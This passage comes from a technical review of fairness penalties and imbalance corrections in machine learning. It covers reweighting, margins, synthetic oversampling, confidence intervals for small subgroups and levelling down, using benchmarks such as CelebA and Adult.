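| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 54.0 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 45.9 | 52.3 | 57.1 | 73.3 |
| Independence penalty on predictions | 23.9 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| FairSplit | 18.3 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The imbalance hardly affected FairSplit or the simpler independence penalty, which applies HSIC to the predictions, but adversarial debiasing lost most of its benefit. In adversarial debiasing, a second network learns to infer the attribute while the main network learns to prevent it. The benefit probably shrank because the second network could be right 95% of the time by always guessing the larger group, which left it little to learn. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) give a similar explanation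 for adversarial methods in general.

The good result for the independence penalty is more surprising, because the multiplier in plain HSIC is about 26 times smaller when a group's share is 5% than when it is 42%. A λ tuned on the ordinary mix was evidently still strong enough. Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a bound on the parity gap between average outputs. For the same HSIC value, this bound is about five times looser at 5% than at 42%.

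In the 95/5 test, FairSplit's average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, was 80.7%, against 84.1% for ordinary training. The difference was slightly larger with the ordinary mix (80.4% against 84.5%). These results don't rule out extra harm to the smaller group from the imbalance, because average precision depends only on the order of the scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes how many people the model accepts without changing the order, so a model that applies the majority's acceptance rate to everyone can have the same average precision as one that applies the minority's.

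The parity gap also cannot show which group's base rate the two groups' rates are close to, because it only compares those rates with each other. Shkabrii and colleagues do not report errors by sex or say which sex they cut, so their result is compatible with a heavier burden on the smaller group.

The published gaps allow a rough estimate of that burden. The base rates are about 68% for women and 28% for men, a difference of 40 points. If equalized odds held exactly, a parity gap of 18.2 points would imply a true positive rate about 45 points above the false positive rate. If women were the majority and the model accepted them at their base rate, the error would be about 24% for women and 32% for men. If men were the majority and were accepted at their base rate, it would be about 22% for men and 32% for women. The smaller group would be 8 to 10 points worse off, much less than the pull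 could cause if true and false positive rates were not roughly equal across the two groups.

Shkabrii and colleagues also ran a controlled test of the base-rate difference, using a frozen CLIP network to predict whether people were smiling. They kept the shares of men, women and smiling people constant and changed only how smiling was divided between the sexes:

| Difference in base rates | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, FairSplit | Loss of average precision |
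|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

The harm from the penalty barely changes as the difference in base rates rises from 5 to 15 points. Beyond that, it grows faster than the difference does, even though FairSplit removes only about half of the gap in most rows. A parity penalty is therefore much less risky when groups differ greatly in size but have nearly equal base rates than when they differ in both.

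### Varying groups and classes together

The best test for rare cells would vary group and class proportions independently, with and without a penalty. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) resamples the Adult dataset to many combinations of the two ratios, but trains only ordinary classifiers without a penalty. It also keeps each group's share the same in both classes. This makes the base rates equal, which would remove the pull towards the majority even if a parity penalty were added.

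Han and colleagues come closer to this case, testing eight methods for reducing bias on top of frozen text features. Their main task is to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the two groups are tweets in African American English and Standard American English. In one set of experiments, 90% of the training tweets are happy, and the share of these written in African American English varies from 10% to 90%. The share of sad tweets in African American English correspondingly falls from 90% to 10%, so the group makes up between 18% and 82% of all training tweets. At either extreme, the smallest combination of class and group has only 1% of the data. The test set has equal numbers of each combination, so errors on rare combinations count as much as errors on common ones.

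Two of the eight methods penalize differences in loss between cells. The first compares the groups only within each class. The second compares each cell's loss with the overall loss, so it also reduces differences between classes. The second penalty and reweighting were the two most accurate methods throughout, and the second penalty's fairness stayed steady as the mix changed. The first penalty was more sensitive to the mix. This makes sense because it doesn't penalize high loss on the rare class when both groups have the same loss there.

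On a second task, predicting which of 28 occupations a biography describes, the broader penalty was best when classes and groups were both unbalanced. But the narrower penalty gave fairer results when Han and colleagues varied only the balance of men and women within each occupation. A third method, which changes how often it samples each cell during training, stopped with an error when a batch had no members of the smallest cell.

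These experiments measure differences in true positive rates, so they do not test Lei and colleagues' theorem about parity. They do show that the class ratio can change which penalty works best. When the groups were equally represented within each class, changing the class ratio hardly affected fairness but reduced the accuracy of most methods.

*Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (2021) also separates the two kinds of imbalance. It holds the strength of the link between group and class constant while raising the share of the positive class from 70% to 90%. A loss adjusted only for rare classes gave the highest F-score (a measure that combines precision and recall) but did poorly on fairness. Adding a fairness penalty to a loss of the same family gave a more stable compromise between the two.

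How much a penalty appears to raise overall error can depend on the mix of groups in the test data. In the invented population, parity at a 30% shared rate adds 2 percentage points to overall error. If the same model were used in a region where B makes up 30% of people, it would add 6 points, and with equal groups it would add 10. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) describe how a parity penalty can also seem to improve accuracy in the intended population. This can happen when the training data contain too few members of a group, because the penalty incidentally gives that group more weight. They recommend comparing the penalised model with one whose training already corrects for the intended mix of groups.

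Very small groups can also make a method look worse than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests parity constraints applied after training and measures the difference between the most and least favoured groups. Some constraints seemed to widen that difference, but among groups with at least 30 test records, the constraint narrowed it for all six models on COMPAS and Folktables, a collection of census data. Smaller groups accounted for only 8 of the 1,235 COMPAS test records and 30 of the 20,000 in Folktables.

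## Correcting the imbalance alongside the penalty

Unequal group and class sizes can create a gap between groups even without a penalty, so it makes sense to correct the imbalance first and see how much of the gap remains. However, every correction relies on the same few examples from the rarest combination of group and class.

### How imbalance alone creates a gap

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that unequal base rates and unequal group sizes can each produce an equal opportunity gap. The paper considers a model that does not take the group as an input and accepts anyone whose chance of being positive, given their features, is at least 50%.

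Unequal base rates work through the odds. In the invented population, group B has 100 positives and 900 negatives, and it would need 386 positives to match A's base rate of 30%. Adding them would multiply a person's odds of being positive by

1 + 2.86 × (B's share of the positives who have that person's features)

For features that only B's positives have, the extra positives would multiply the odds by 3.86, enough to lift a 21% chance to 50%. Without the extra positives, the model rejects people with these features whose chance is between 21% and 50%. For features that only A's positives have, the extra positives would not change the odds. The lost true positives therefore come mostly from B, even though each rejection is the best guess on the actual data.

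Group size can matter even when base rates are equal. Suppose that 30% of each group is ill, and that 20% of each group shows an ambiguous pattern of symptoms. Among people with the pattern, 75% are ill in group B but only 30% in group A. Everyone else who is ill has unmistakable symptoms. If the groups are equally large, 52.5% of people with the pattern are ill, so the model classifies them all as ill and misses no one who is ill. If B is only 10% of the data and the rates within each group stay the same, 34.5% of people with the pattern are ill, so the model classifies them all as healthy. It then misses half of the ill people in B and a fifth of those in A, a gap of 30 percentage points.

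The gap appears all at once here because everyone with ambiguous symptoms looks the same. Ma and colleagues prove that under three conditions the gap grows at least in proportion to the amount by which A's share of the data exceeds one half:

- Just below the model's threshold, members of B are more likely to be positive than members of A with the same features.
- B's share of the positives there is larger than its share of positives overall.
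- Enough positives lie close to the threshold.

These conditions must hold by margins that do not shrink towards zero as A's share grows, and B's true positive rate must be no higher than A's when the groups are equally large. A low base rate in B works against the result, because it makes B's members less likely to be positive than similar members of A. In the invented population, the shortage of B's members could therefore do less damage than the difference in base rates, or even make the model more lenient towards B.

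In simulations, Ma and colleagues cut group B from 3,000 to 60 of 6,000 training examples while keeping the classes equally common. The gap generally grew while overall performance stayed fairly stable, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. When they instead cut B's positives from 1,500 to 30, the gap rose, then fell because the model began to miss positives in both groups.

### Equalising groups, classes or cells

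The simplest corrections change how much each part of the data counts. Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies each example's loss by N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the size of the group, class or cell to which the example belongs. The choice between these matters a great deal on CelebA:

| What the weights equalise | Blond men's share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% |
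| Group sizes | 1.0% |
| Class sizes | 2.9% |
| Cell sizes | 25% |
| Cell sizes, with no weight above 10 | 2.8% |

Weighting by sex barely helps blond men, because the data has plenty of men. Weighting by hair colour mostly helps blond women. Only cell weights correct the shortage of blond men, but they give each blond man a weight of 117, so one photograph mislabelled as a blond man counts as much as 52 photographs of non-blond women. A cap prevents this, but a cap of 10 removes nearly all of the correction on CelebA, so it is better to choose the cap by checking the resulting shares than to copy a round number.

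Subsampling makes the cells equal in size by discarding data. CelebA would shrink from 162,770 images to 5,548, with 1,387 in each cell. This avoids large weights, but a large network can easily memorise so few images, so subsampling is better suited to last-layer tuning. Generating synthetic examples enlarges the small cells instead, and would require about 70,000 synthetic images of blond men.

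With unlimited data and perfect synthetic examples, all three ways of equalizing the cells produce the same model. In the invented population, equal cells make one positive from B count as much as nine negatives from B. A model that knows the group would then accept members of B whose chance of being positive is at least 10%, and members of A whose chance is at least 30%. This changes decisions much more than most penalties do and produces many false positives. Anyone who needs calibrated probabilities has to undo the shift after training, which may bring back part of the gap.

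Having equal numbers of examples in each combination of group and class does not guarantee equal true positive rates either. If B's positives resemble negatives more than A's positives do, a gap remains no matter how many of B's positives the training data includes.

### Weighting only part of the way

Sometimes the aim is to match a known population and not to equalise anything. A hospital's training data might include 1% women when half of its future patients will be women. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan study this problem with the loss

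w × average loss in B + (1 − w) × average loss in A

Ordinary training sets w to B's share of the training data, and full weighting sets it to B's share of the target population. They bound the expected excess error on the target population by

c₁ × (w − target share)² + c₂ × (w²/n_B + (1 − w)²/n_A)

The first term is the cost of training for the wrong population, and c₁ is larger when the two groups need different models. The second is noise from limited data, with n_B and n_A as the numbers of training examples. The bound is lowest at

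w = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share

where γ lies between 0 and 1. It is closer to 1, meaning less correction, when B has few examples or the groups are similar. The constants are hard to know, so Asiaee and Aryan usually choose γ by cross-validation.

The noise term explains why full weighting is unstable. With 500 training examples, five of them women, full weighting to a 50% target gives each woman 99 times the weight of a man. The noise is then as large as with a training set of 20 people. At w = 0.10, it is as large as with 275 people.

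Asiaee and Aryan tested this case on Adult, with 1% women in training and 50% in the target. These are the accuracies on the target population in per cent, averaged over 20 runs:

| Training examples | No weighting | Full weighting | Partial weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| 500 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| 1,000 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 82.4 |

At 500 examples, partial weighting was 1 point more accurate than full weighting, and its results varied about a quarter as much between runs. But it was only 0.2 points more accurate than no weighting. With five women to learn from, partial weighting helped mostly by avoiding overcorrection. The accuracies are for the whole target population, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for women.

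### When a penalty only seems to improve accuracy

A parity penalty can seem to improve accuracy because it incidentally gives more weight to a group that is underrepresented in training. Asiaee and Aryan illustrate this on Adult with 1,000 training examples. Women made up 5% of the training data and 50% of the target. The uncorrected model was 74.8% accurate and the model with a parity penalty 76.2%, so the penalty seemed to add 1.4 points. Partial weighting without a penalty reached 77.5%, which is 1.3 points higher than the model with the penalty.

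The argument is sound, but these figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect. A model that predicted low income for everyone would be about 79% accurate on a population with equal numbers of men and women, and all three models were less accurate than that. The uncorrected model was also far less accurate than in the experiment with only 1% women.

The estimate of how much accuracy is lost to parity itself should also be treated with caution. When women made up 10% of the training data, the model with partial weighting was 83.1% accurate. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy to 78.5% and almost closed the parity gap. A model that predicted low income for nearly everyone would give much the same result, so some of the 4.6-point loss may come from a penalty strong enough to make the model collapse.

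### Larger margins for rare cells

A margin changes what the model has to achieve on an example, whereas a weight changes how much the example counts. During training, *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) subtracts an amount Δ from the score of the correct label, so the example keeps contributing a substantial loss until that label leads by more than Δ. After training, the model makes predictions without Δ, so it needs no group labels to make them.

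The margin has one part for the class and an extra part for the smaller group within it:

Δ = C/ñ^(1/4) + δ

Here C sets the overall size of the margins, and δ is zero for the larger cell in each class and tuned for the smaller one. The adjusted class size ñ comes from

1/√ñ = 1/√(class size) + 2α × (sum of 1/√(cell size) over the cells in the class)

where α is the importance of fairness. The method therefore targets both rare classes and rare cells. On CelebA, however, the formula for ñ does little for blond men at the settings that Deng and colleagues tried. With α at zero, the class part of the margin is 1.55 times as large for blond people as for others. At 0.01, the highest value in their search, it is 1.58 times as large. Any special treatment of blond men has to come mainly from δ.

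Deng and colleagues combined these margins with the reductions approach, set to allow an equalized odds gap of 1 point in training. They also normalised the last layer, which stops the network from meeting the margins simply by making all its scores larger. These are the test accuracies on CelebA in per cent, with the gap in percentage points:

| Loss | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Equalized odds gap |
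|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 90.3 | 96.1 | 93.1 | 72.8 | 20.3 |
| Margins by class size only | 95.5 | 94.2 | 87.1 | 81.7 | 5.4 |
| FIFA | 95.5 | 92.7 | 87.2 | 84.4 | 2.8 |

FIFA's accuracy on blond men was 12 points higher than that of ordinary cross-entropy, a real gain for the rarest cell. Its accuracy on blond women was 6 points lower, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing of the accuracy gap between blond men and women. Using margins based on class size alone gives most of the same improvement. FIFA correctly classified five more of the 180 blond men in the test set than that method did. Deng and colleagues chose each method's settings by its test results, which favours FIFA because it has more settings to tune.

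### Worst-case weights within each class

Fixed weights and margins depend on counts, but a rare cell is not always the one the model gets wrong. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents FairDRO, which sets the weights by the model's current errors. Unlike worst-case optimisation over group proportions, FairDRO does this separately for each class, so it compares blond women only with blond men.

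For a class with k groups, group g gets the weight

1/k + √(ρ/k) × (L_g − L̄) / √(sum of (L_h − L̄)² over all groups h)

where L_g is the group's error rate, L̄ is the average of the groups' error rates, and ρ sets the strength. With two groups, this simplifies to (1 + √ρ)/2 for the group with more errors and (1 − √ρ)/2 for the other. The weighted loss for the class is then

average loss of the two groups + (√ρ/2) × gap between them

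so reweighting in this way is the same as adding a balance penalty with λ = √ρ/2. The choice between a penalty and reweighting is partly a choice about how to optimise the same objective.

The simplified weights depend on which group is behind, not on how far behind it is. When the error rates are close, one changed prediction can swap the weights, and with few examples in a cell such changes are mostly noise. Jung and colleagues saw the weights oscillate, and reduced this by calculating errors on the full training set and making smaller updates as training went on. If ρ exceeds 1, the better-served group's weight is negative, so the objective rewards making the model worse for that group. Like an error-based penalty, the method has no difference in training error to correct once the network fits every training example.

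Jung and colleagues compared FairDRO with three reweighting methods, four penalties and two constrained methods. Every method, including the one without a fairness term, started from a loss that weighted each cell equally, so the comparison shows what these methods add once the imbalance in numbers is corrected. FairDRO gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on Adult, COMPAS and a collection of online comments. On UTKFace, a penalty that also learned from a second model reached higher accuracy, while the other reweighting methods did little to improve fairness. In the ablation study, optimising the gap directly, with cross-entropy in place of the error rate, worked less well than FairDRO's weights on every dataset. The final accuracies also weighted each cell equally, so they may differ in the real population.

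### Synthetic examples with a limit on lost accuracy

Ma and colleagues also test whether artificial examples work better than weights. One of their generators, SMOTE, creates a new example by picking a point between a real example and one of its near neighbours. ADASYN works similarly but adds more examples where the classes are hard to separate. Both can fill in sparse regions of a cell, which weights cannot do, but neither can produce kinds of people unlike those in the real examples. A generator trained on other data could, but it might represent them inaccurately.

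Bringing every cell up to the size of the largest is the obvious plan, though not necessarily the best. Ma and colleagues' alternative, called ACASA, searches for the number of synthetic examples to add to each cell:

1. Start with no synthetic examples, and measure the gap and the error by cross-validation on real examples.
2. Try adding or removing synthetic examples in one cell at a time.
3. Discard any change that raises the error by more than a set limit above the starting level. Their simulation used 1 point.
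4. Keep the remaining change that gives the smallest gap, and repeat until no change narrows the gap by more than a threshold, which was 0.3 points. Before stopping, the program also checks nearby combinations of changes.

In the simulation, A had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives, and B had 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives. The model was a logistic regression, and the results are averages over 200 runs:

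| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy on a test set with equal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 | 61.9 |
| Equal cells, by weighting | 23.6 | 73.5 |
| Equal cells, by SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6 |
| Equal cells, by ADASYN | 20.6 | 75.8 |
| ACASA, by weighting | 16.7 | 73.1 |
| ACASA, by SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3 |
| ACASA, by ADASYN | 15.3 | 75.2 |

The choice of cells mattered more than the choice of generator. ACASA with plain weights had a smaller gap than any version with equal cells. The large gains in accuracy are partly due to the test set, which has equal cells and so favors training on equal cells. The best version still left a gap of 14.5 points, which a penalty or separate thresholds would still need to address.

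On COMPAS, with sex as the attribute, Ma and colleagues again found smaller gaps with ACASA than with equal cells. Most of the improvement came from the first change the search accepted. When they then set separate thresholds for men and women, equal cells sometimes gave lower accuracy than the original data.

ACASA is weak on rare cells because its search relies on noisy estimates. If B has only 100 positives, the standard error of its true positive rate is about 4 points, more than ten times the improvement the search looks for. Testing every option on the same people cancels some of this noise, but a long search would still find changes that help by chance. The simulated corrections also became unstable when B was smallest.

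### A penalty and reweighting on the same eye scans

In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare a penalty directly with reweighting. They trained low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images and text and has about 8 billion parameters, on 7,000 images of the back of the eye. The patients were 90.3% non-Hispanic and 4.3% Hispanic, and 5.4% had no recorded ethnicity.

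The weights were inverse group frequencies with a cap of 10, so they targeted group size and ignored the diagnosis. The cap applied to both small groups, whose weights would otherwise have been about 23 and 19. Without it, batches with only minority patients raised the loss to as much as 30 times its usual level. The penalty was λ times the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy, with the average probability of the correct label standing in for accuracy. These are the test results in per cent, with λ = 0.5:

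| Method | Overall accuracy | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic | Unknown | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | 53.5 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 52.8 | 3.8 |
| Penalty | 53.6 | 53.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 6.0 |
| Reweighting | 53.2 | 53.1 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 1.2 |
| Both | 53.5 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 52.8 | 3.8 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that reweighting cut the gap by 69% and is the more robust choice under severe imbalance. The percentages imply that the test set had only 76 Hispanic patients, and that the model was right about 43 of them without reweighting and 41 with it. The model was already most accurate for Hispanic patients, so the gap narrowed because it got two more of them wrong. The penalty's larger gap comes from one more correct answer among Hispanic patients and one fewer among patients of unknown ethnicity.

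Other results also suggest noise. The gap rose from 2.1 points at λ = 0.1 to 6.0 at 0.5, then fell to 2.0 at 1.0, and each figure comes from a single training run. All the models barely exceeded the 50% accuracy of the model before training.

The penalty may also have had little chance to work. Training used batches of two patients and combined the updates from four batches. About 82% of batches contained only one group, so if the program calculated the penalty within each batch, it usually had no second group for comparison. The printed reweighting formula also counts rarity twice, because it multiplies each group's average loss by the inverse frequency, and averaging has already removed the effect of group size. Applying the weights to individual losses would correct this.

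This study therefore cannot show whether a penalty or reweighting is better. Han and colleagues' comparison on tweets, in which both approaches did well, is more informative.

### When rebalancing makes little difference

Some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points while keeping the total number of examples fixed. On chest X-rays, a model fine-tuned without any older patients was as accurate for them as one fine-tuned only on older patients. But on skin lesion images, accuracy for one image source was almost 10 points lower when fine-tuning left that source out.

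Overlap between the groups in the model's internal features was a better guide to which groups would benefit than the usual explanations were. If people with the same label have similar features in both groups, the model can learn what it needs for one group from examples of the other. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit, since groups that were rare in the original training data, groups that the model served badly, and groups with very uneven classes all sometimes failed to improve.

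Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for last-layer tuning. Let ε be the total variation distance between the groups' features within each class, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Changing the mix of groups can then change a group's accuracy by at most

2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy stays the same, no group's accuracy can change by more than 6 points. The bound is often loose, because estimates of ε from limited data tend to be too high. When handwritten digits were split by colour, which did not matter to the task, the estimate was about 0.08, close to the value for random splits. An ε of 0.08 would still allow a change of 16 points.

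The correlation is more useful than the bound. Groups further apart in the features responded more to rebalancing, including when Alloula and colleagues updated the whole network. In two large chest X-ray models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

An engineer can run a similar check by training a small classifier, separately for each class, to recognise the group from the frozen features. If the classifier does no better than chance on new people, rebalancing the groups will probably not help. Correcting the cells might still help, because Alloula and colleagues changed the shares of whole groups, whereas CelebA already has enough men and is short only of blond men. The check is also unreliable for cells with a few dozen members, where it would be most useful.

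### Choosing a correction by the size of the rarest cell

No study here tested cut-offs for choosing between these corrections, so the cut-offs below are a judgement based on those studies and on how precisely a true positive rate can be estimated from a cell of each size. Each cut-off is the number of training examples in the rarest cell after the engineer has set some aside for validation and testing. For a true positive rate of 80%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 30 examples, 3 with 200 and 1 with 1,000.

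| Examples in the rarest cell | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | Collect more before trying to close the gap. Until then, use no weights or mild ones, and do not rely on synthetic examples made from this cell alone. |
| 30 to 200 | Train only the last layer. Choose partial cell weights by cross-validation from a short list, and avoid any search over individual cells. |
| 200 to 1,000 | Train the last layer on equal cells, by subsampling or weighting, and compare this with partial weights. |
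| More than 1,000 | Consider updating more of the network. Margins, class-wise weights and an ACASA-style search become worth the extra tuning. |

The total size of the dataset matters too. A cell of 1,000 is easy to balance against cells of 3,000, but fully weighting it against cells of a million would again let a few people dominate the loss. Partial weights or subsampling are then safer, even though the cell is above the last cut-off.

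The engineer should always correct the imbalance before adding the penalty, and compare the result with the corrected model without the penalty. λ needs tuning again after the correction, because shifting B's threshold by the same amount takes a λ 25 times as large with four equal cells as it does when B's positives are 1% of the data. An engineer who keeps the old λ after balancing the cells could easily conclude that the penalty does nothing.

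## Checking whether the adapted model is fairer

An engineer can also easily conclude that a penalty worked when it did not. The gap between groups on a test set can shrink by chance, or because the model got worse for the group it used to serve well. The following four checks, done in order, catch most of these mistakes. They use data from the people the engineer set aside for testing before training.

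1. Count the test examples in every cell and calculate the model's error rate in each.
2. Put a confidence interval around the gap.
3. Compare each group's rates with those of the model before adaptation.
4. Compare the model with simple baselines at the same accuracy.

### What 180 blond men can show

The group counts come first because they limit what the other checks can show. *ExMap* gives these counts for CelebA's official test set. The last column is the 95% confidence interval for an error rate near 50%.

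| Cell | Test images | Interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | ±1.0 |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | ±1.1 |
| Blond women | 2,480 | ±2.0 |
| Blond men | 180 | ±7.3 |

For the gap between two cells with rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the 95% interval is approximately

±1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If the true positive rates of blond men and blond women are both near 50%, the interval on the difference between them is ±7.6 points, so a measured difference of 5 points cannot be distinguished from zero. Adding more women would barely narrow the interval, because 93% of the variance comes from the men. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 455 blond men.

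The interval is narrower for a more accurate model, but often still wider than the differences that papers report. For example, FIFA's 2.8-point gap between blond women and blond men has an interval from about −3 to 8 points. *HSFM* (2026) also uses a reduced version of CelebA with 100 test images in each cell, where the interval is ±14 points when accuracy is near 50%.

The formula fails in very small cells. If a model finds nine of ten positives, the formula gives an upper limit of 109%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 60% to 98%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing performance by subgroup, uses this interval for such rates. Another common method is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the test set, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), the bootstrap is unreliable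 for extremely small samples. If the model finds all ten positives, for example, every resample also contains ten successes, so the bootstrap interval has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

### Intersecting attributes

Combining attributes creates more, smaller cells. If the 180 blond men were spread evenly over five age bands, each band would have 36 men and an interval of ±16 points. Splitting each band evenly among four ethnic groups would leave nine men per cell and an interval of about ±33 points.

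With two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, an auditor can form 89 groups by fixing one, two or all three attributes. Even if the model served them all equally well, about four would show a statistically significant difference at the 95% level by chance. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups is even more misleading. If ten groups have 30 positives each and the model's true positive rate is 80% in all of them, the measured rates of the best and worst groups will still differ by about 22 points on average.

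*meval* deals with this by letting the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. It then displays the groups that rank highest on both the size of the disparity and the statistical evidence for it. This makes the output readable, but a minimum size can leave the smallest groups out. It would be better to list them with their counts and mark them as unmeasured.

### Variation between training runs

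The intervals so far describe one fixed model. They are enough for deciding whether to deploy that model, but a claim that the penalty works also has to hold across training runs. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites research in which changing only the random seed greatly altered fairness. It also cites a study of clinical text in which bias-reduction methods brought no statistically significant improvement once the researchers accounted for randomness in training.

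How much the fairness gap varies depends on the method and the data. In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021), five runs with different seeds gave gaps between 4.1 and 5.6 points, which is quite stable. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people from each of several datasets. In one version they trained a new model on each sample, and in the other they measured one fixed model's gap on each sample. The gaps varied widely on some datasets, such as one of home-equity credit applications.

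More runs do not make up for a small test set. Suppose the gap on CelebA has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, on top of the sampling error from the 180 blond men in the test set. The interval for the method is then ±9.6 points with one run and ±8.0 with five. Even a thousand runs could not bring it below ±7.6, because every run is tested on the same 180 men.

Published intervals often leave out this variation. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates corrections made to early warning systems after training, uses 5,000 bootstrap samples for each result but keeps each method's learned parameters fixed. Its smallest group, people of unknown gender, has 42 members in the test set. For a rate near 50% in that group, sampling error alone would produce an interval of ±15 points. The interval for a true positive rate near 50% would be wider, because that rate uses only some of the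 42.

### Comparing with the old model and with simple baselines

An engineer can measure the change from the unadapted model more precisely than the gap itself, because both models can be tested on the same people. Only people whose predictions changed contribute to the difference. Suppose that, of 180 blond men, the adapted model correctly labels 20 whom the unadapted model got wrong, and mislabels 8 whom it got right. The true positive rate has then risen by 6.7 points, with an interval of ±5.7. If each model had been tested on a different set of 180 men, the interval would be about ±10 points at rates near 50%. The paired comparison requires each person's prediction from the unadapted model, so these predictions are worth saving.

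A smaller gap also means little if a much simpler method achieves it at the same accuracy. A crude baseline that nobody would deploy is to replace a random half of the old model's predictions with "not blond". This halves every gap in true and false positive rates. Mao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94.6% for ordinary training on CelebA, and 86.7% of the test images show people who are not blond, so accuracy would fall only to about 91%. A penalty that halves the gap but lowers accuracy by 4 points does no better than this baseline.

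Training on balanced data is a stronger alternative to the penalty. In the same experiment by Mao and colleagues, it raised accuracy on the worst cell from 26.8% to 78.9% without any penalty, while average accuracy fell to 83.5%. Partial weights or separate thresholds might achieve a similar result with a smaller loss of average accuracy. A fair comparison traces each method's whole frontier between accuracy and fairness, then compares the gaps at the same accuracy.

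### Levelling down

Suppose a screening model finds 90% of the cancers in group A and 60% of those in group B. After adaptation it finds 60% in both. The equal opportunity gap has fallen from 30 points to zero, but nobody in B is better off. If A has 1,000 cancers and B has 100, the model now misses 440 cancers instead of 140. This is called levelling down, and readers can miss it if a report gives only the gap and the overall accuracy.

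Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why equalising true positive rates can lower group A's rate as well as raise group B's. Equal opportunity requires the rates to match but does not fix the level at which they meet. A method that also maximises accuracy therefore changes the least certain decisions in both groups. The best thresholds under a penalty also lower A's rate and raise B's.

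Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data. In each case the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. This is milder than the cancer example, and the researchers acknowledge that such results do not show whether the loss was necessary.

The results for image models are worse. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, including penalties, oversampling and adversarial training, and averaged the results over 13 labels. Every method lowered accuracy for both men and women, including the group the model already served worse, and all but one lowered true positive rates. As with MinDiff in wide networks, the gaps vanished in training, but a general loss of quality can still narrow the gap on new images.

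This shows that levelling down is common when people train large image networks in full, but not how common it is elsewhere. All 13 labels come from one dataset with one sensitive attribute, and Zietlow and colleagues did not test penalties on the last layer alone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down on purpose can be right when groups compete for a limited resource, such as college athletics funding, or as a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon, for instance, stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Neither reason fits screening well, because finding a cancer in one patient does not normally prevent a doctor from finding one in another. If a hospital can follow up only a fixed number of patients, however, places for B may have to come from A.

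### Minimum rates and worst-off groups

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group. An engineer could write this as a penalty:

λ × sum over groups of max(0, minimum − true positive rate)

With a minimum true positive rate of 80%, group A at 90% adds nothing to the penalty and group B at 60% adds 20 points. Making A worse does not reduce the penalty. Once B reaches 80%, the penalty is zero, but a gap of 10 points remains, which the engineer has to be willing to defend. The engineer also needs to limit false positives, because a model that accepts everyone meets any minimum true positive rate.

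Mittelstadt and colleagues tried the idea on the Adult dataset, with a separate threshold for each group. As they raised the minimum share of positive predictions, the disadvantaged group's share rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. They showed results on the training data because results on new data were too noisy to plot clearly. The method does not make up for a shortage of data. For equal opportunity, there were so few positives that fewer than ten distinct trade-offs remained.

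Another option is to minimise the error of the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by that error instead of by the gap between groups. On CelebA, this works only if each "group" is a cell, meaning a combination of sex and hair colour such as blond men. Men in the test set are 97.7% non-blond, so a model that misses every blond man can still be almost 98% accurate for men.

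Zietlow and colleagues' own training method shows how much the choice matters. They generated synthetic faces by blending similar images, and in the adaptive version they kept adding faces to whichever group was doing worst on held-out data. When the groups were just men and women, with 10,000 training images, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the equal opportunity gap grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. When they used all four cells and about 160,000 images, the results were as follows, averaged over 32 labels:

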